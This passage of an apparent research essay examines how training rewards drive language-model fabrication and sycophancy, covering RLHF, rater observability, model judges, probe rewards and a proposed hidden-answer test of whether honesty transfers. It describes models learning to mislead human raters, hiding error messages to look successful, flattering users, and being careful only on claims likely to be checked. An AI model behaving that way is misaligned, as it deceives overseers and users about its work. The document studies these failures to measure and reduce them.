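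The software around the model could also explain the decline in fake references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found almost no invented ones. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The remaining errors were small mistakes in the details and real papers cited for claims they don't support, the same pattern as in *HalluHard*. Code that filters citations can therefore produce this pattern without changing what the model has learned.

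Greater knowledge may also explain part of the decline. On *HalluHard*, the failure rate without search was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full model. Publicity could also have contributed, since Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and a developer is more likely to fix a fault that has embarrassed the industry than an obscure one.

Flattery may have grown because training rewarded it, which is different from a fault remaining because nobody checked for it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it praised all their ideas. According to Gubailovsky, the company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' immediate likes and dislikes.

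### Rewarding what people approve of

Where no program can check an answer, developers have mostly relied on human approval, the least grounded of the rewards in use. In one experiment by Myra Cheng and coauthors (2025), participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers as higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again. A reward based on participants' ratings would therefore have favored the sycophantic version.

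Approval can reward wrong answers even when people are trying to judge correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge either answers about a long text or programs written for a set task. After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. These models are old, but the small study of image descriptions by Pang and colleagues suggests the same problem.

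More careful raters wouldn't solve the problem if they can see only part of what happened. Lang and colleagues (2024) analyse this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A rater who sees an observation *o*, such as a log, has to estimate the value of the work from everything that might have produced it:

$$\hat{R}(o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,R(s)$$

Here *s* is what really happened and *R*(*s*) is its value. Suppose an agent has to install software, with a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the log contains an error message, the rater knows the installation failed and the agent earns 0. If the log has no error message, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked, and the agent earns 0.9. An agent that fails can therefore gain 0.9 by hiding the error message, even if the rater reasons perfectly from the log.

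Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF leads an agent to make its work look better than it is or to waste effort on making good work visible. They also show that a developer who models what the rater could see can sometimes recover the true values. In other realistic cases, the feedback is consistent with several possible sets of values, and the developer needs better observations, such as the full log.

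### Rubrics and model judges

A developer can also break a judgment into a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another model score each one. How grounded the scores are depends on the criteria and on what the judging model is given. For a medical answer, one criterion might be whether it names a guideline, which the judge can check from the answer alone. Another might be whether the guideline recommends the stated dose, which the judge needs the guideline to check. If the judge has only the answer, both criteria reward text that looks well sourced.

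*HalluHard* shows how much a judge's accuracy depends on the evidence it can read. The judge in SAFE, an earlier method, receives only short extracts from search results, and its verdicts on whether sources supported claims matched those of human annotators 81.8% of the time. The new judge, which can read whole documents, matched them 87.9% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, but they needed about ten hours to check about 120 claims, so a developer could hardly pay people to check every answer in a training run.

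Agreement of 88% may be good enough for a test, where the judge's errors may partly cancel out, but not for a reward. If the judge regularly misses one kind of unsupported claim during training, the model will make that kind of claim more often.

Model judges also have biases. Queen and Zou found that the judges' preference for longer answers had weakened, but their preference for their own output had grown stronger. A developer who uses one model to judge its successor may therefore reward a style familiar to the judge. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, using a model's rating of overall quality as the reward raised the share of unsupported claims in long texts from 61.9% to 65.4%, while using a model's checks against outside documents cut it to 37.5%.

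Models that judge answers do better when they are given the facts. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked 29 models about its author's life and tested whether other models could find the false statements. The best judges scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of false statements a judge finds with the share of statements it flags that are actually false.

### Rewards from a model's activations

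Judges that consult documents are expensive, so Prasad and colleagues at the company Goodfire used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds possible factual claims, a second estimates whether each is false, and two more grade Gemma's corrections and retractions. Training for about 360 steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge.

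Most of the system's 58% reduction in hallucinations came from repairs during writing rather than from better first drafts. Fixing claims accounted for 12.5 percentage points. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. This supports the view that errors compound, but much of this effect didn't require training. The original model gained 24.9 points the same way when the researchers inserted prompts for corrections into its text. Without inserted corrections, the trained system reduced hallucinations by 31%.

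These rewards are grounded only indirectly, because the probes were trained on Gemini's judgments of the evidence, and each step can add errors. Gemma couldn't earn rewards by changing its own activations, because the probes read those of a frozen copy of the original model. It could still have learned to write false repairs that the probes scored highly. But the probes remained accurate on the trained model, which suggests this wasn't a large problem.

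The 58% figure doesn't show that honesty carries over to uncheckable claims, because the test prompts came from the same eight subject areas as the training prompts, and the probes had learned from claims that Gemini could look up. But probes can score uncheckable claims too. If a model's activations differ between supported and invented claims in the same way on every subject, probes trained on checkable claims could extend the reward to uncheckable ones. Otherwise, the scores would be meaningless for uncheckable claims, where developers need them most.

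### A test with hidden answers

Researchers can train a model only on checkable subjects, then test it on claims whose truth they know but never used in any reward. These claims stand in for uncheckable ones, among which nobody can count fabrications.

*HalluWorld* (2026) shows one way to build such a test. It asks about artificial worlds whose true state the researchers know. On its hardest grid puzzles, GPT-4o hallucinated 31.1% of the time. The newer o3 did so 15.5% of the time, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which is a year newer than o3, 17.1%. Some of these errors may be misreadings of the puzzle rather than inventions. Questions about a part of the world the model hasn't seen would separate the two, because any specific answer would be a guess.

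But a grid puzzle looks like a question that will be checked. A model that has learned which kinds of questions get checked might take care with the puzzle but not with an essay. The hidden test should therefore also include the kinds of claims that usually go unchecked. Researchers could ask about the contents of unpublished letters, or have the model describe its own work on a long task that they have recorded in full. They could also ask for biographies, if volunteers supplied facts that had never been online.

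At least three copies of one starting model would be needed. One would train on maths, code and trivia with a penalty for wrong answers, and another on the same questions with no penalty. The third would get no further training. Let $F_c$ and $F_u$ be the starting model's rates of fabrication on checked and hidden claims, and $F'_c$ and $F'_u$ the rates after training. If fabrication falls on the checked claims, the share of the improvement that carries over is

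$$T = \frac{1 - F'_u/F_u}{1 - F'_c/F_c}$$

Suppose training cuts fabrication from 50% to 20% on checked claims and from 40% to 28% on hidden ones. The relative reductions are 60% and 30%, so *T*, the hidden reduction divided by the checked one, is 0.5. A value near 1 would support the idea that training builds a general habit of honesty, while a value near 0 would mean that the improvement was largely limited to checked claims. A negative value would mean that fabrication rose on hidden claims, as we would expect if training shifts it to claims that can't be tested.

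A model could also get a high *T* by refusing to answer anything unfamiliar. The hidden test should include questions the model has the evidence to answer, such as ones about letters it has been allowed to read, and count how often the model declines them. Finally, the starting model shouldn't have had earlier reinforcement learning, which rules out most commercial models. Outsiders don't know which claims their developers rewarded, so they can't tell which claims were hidden.
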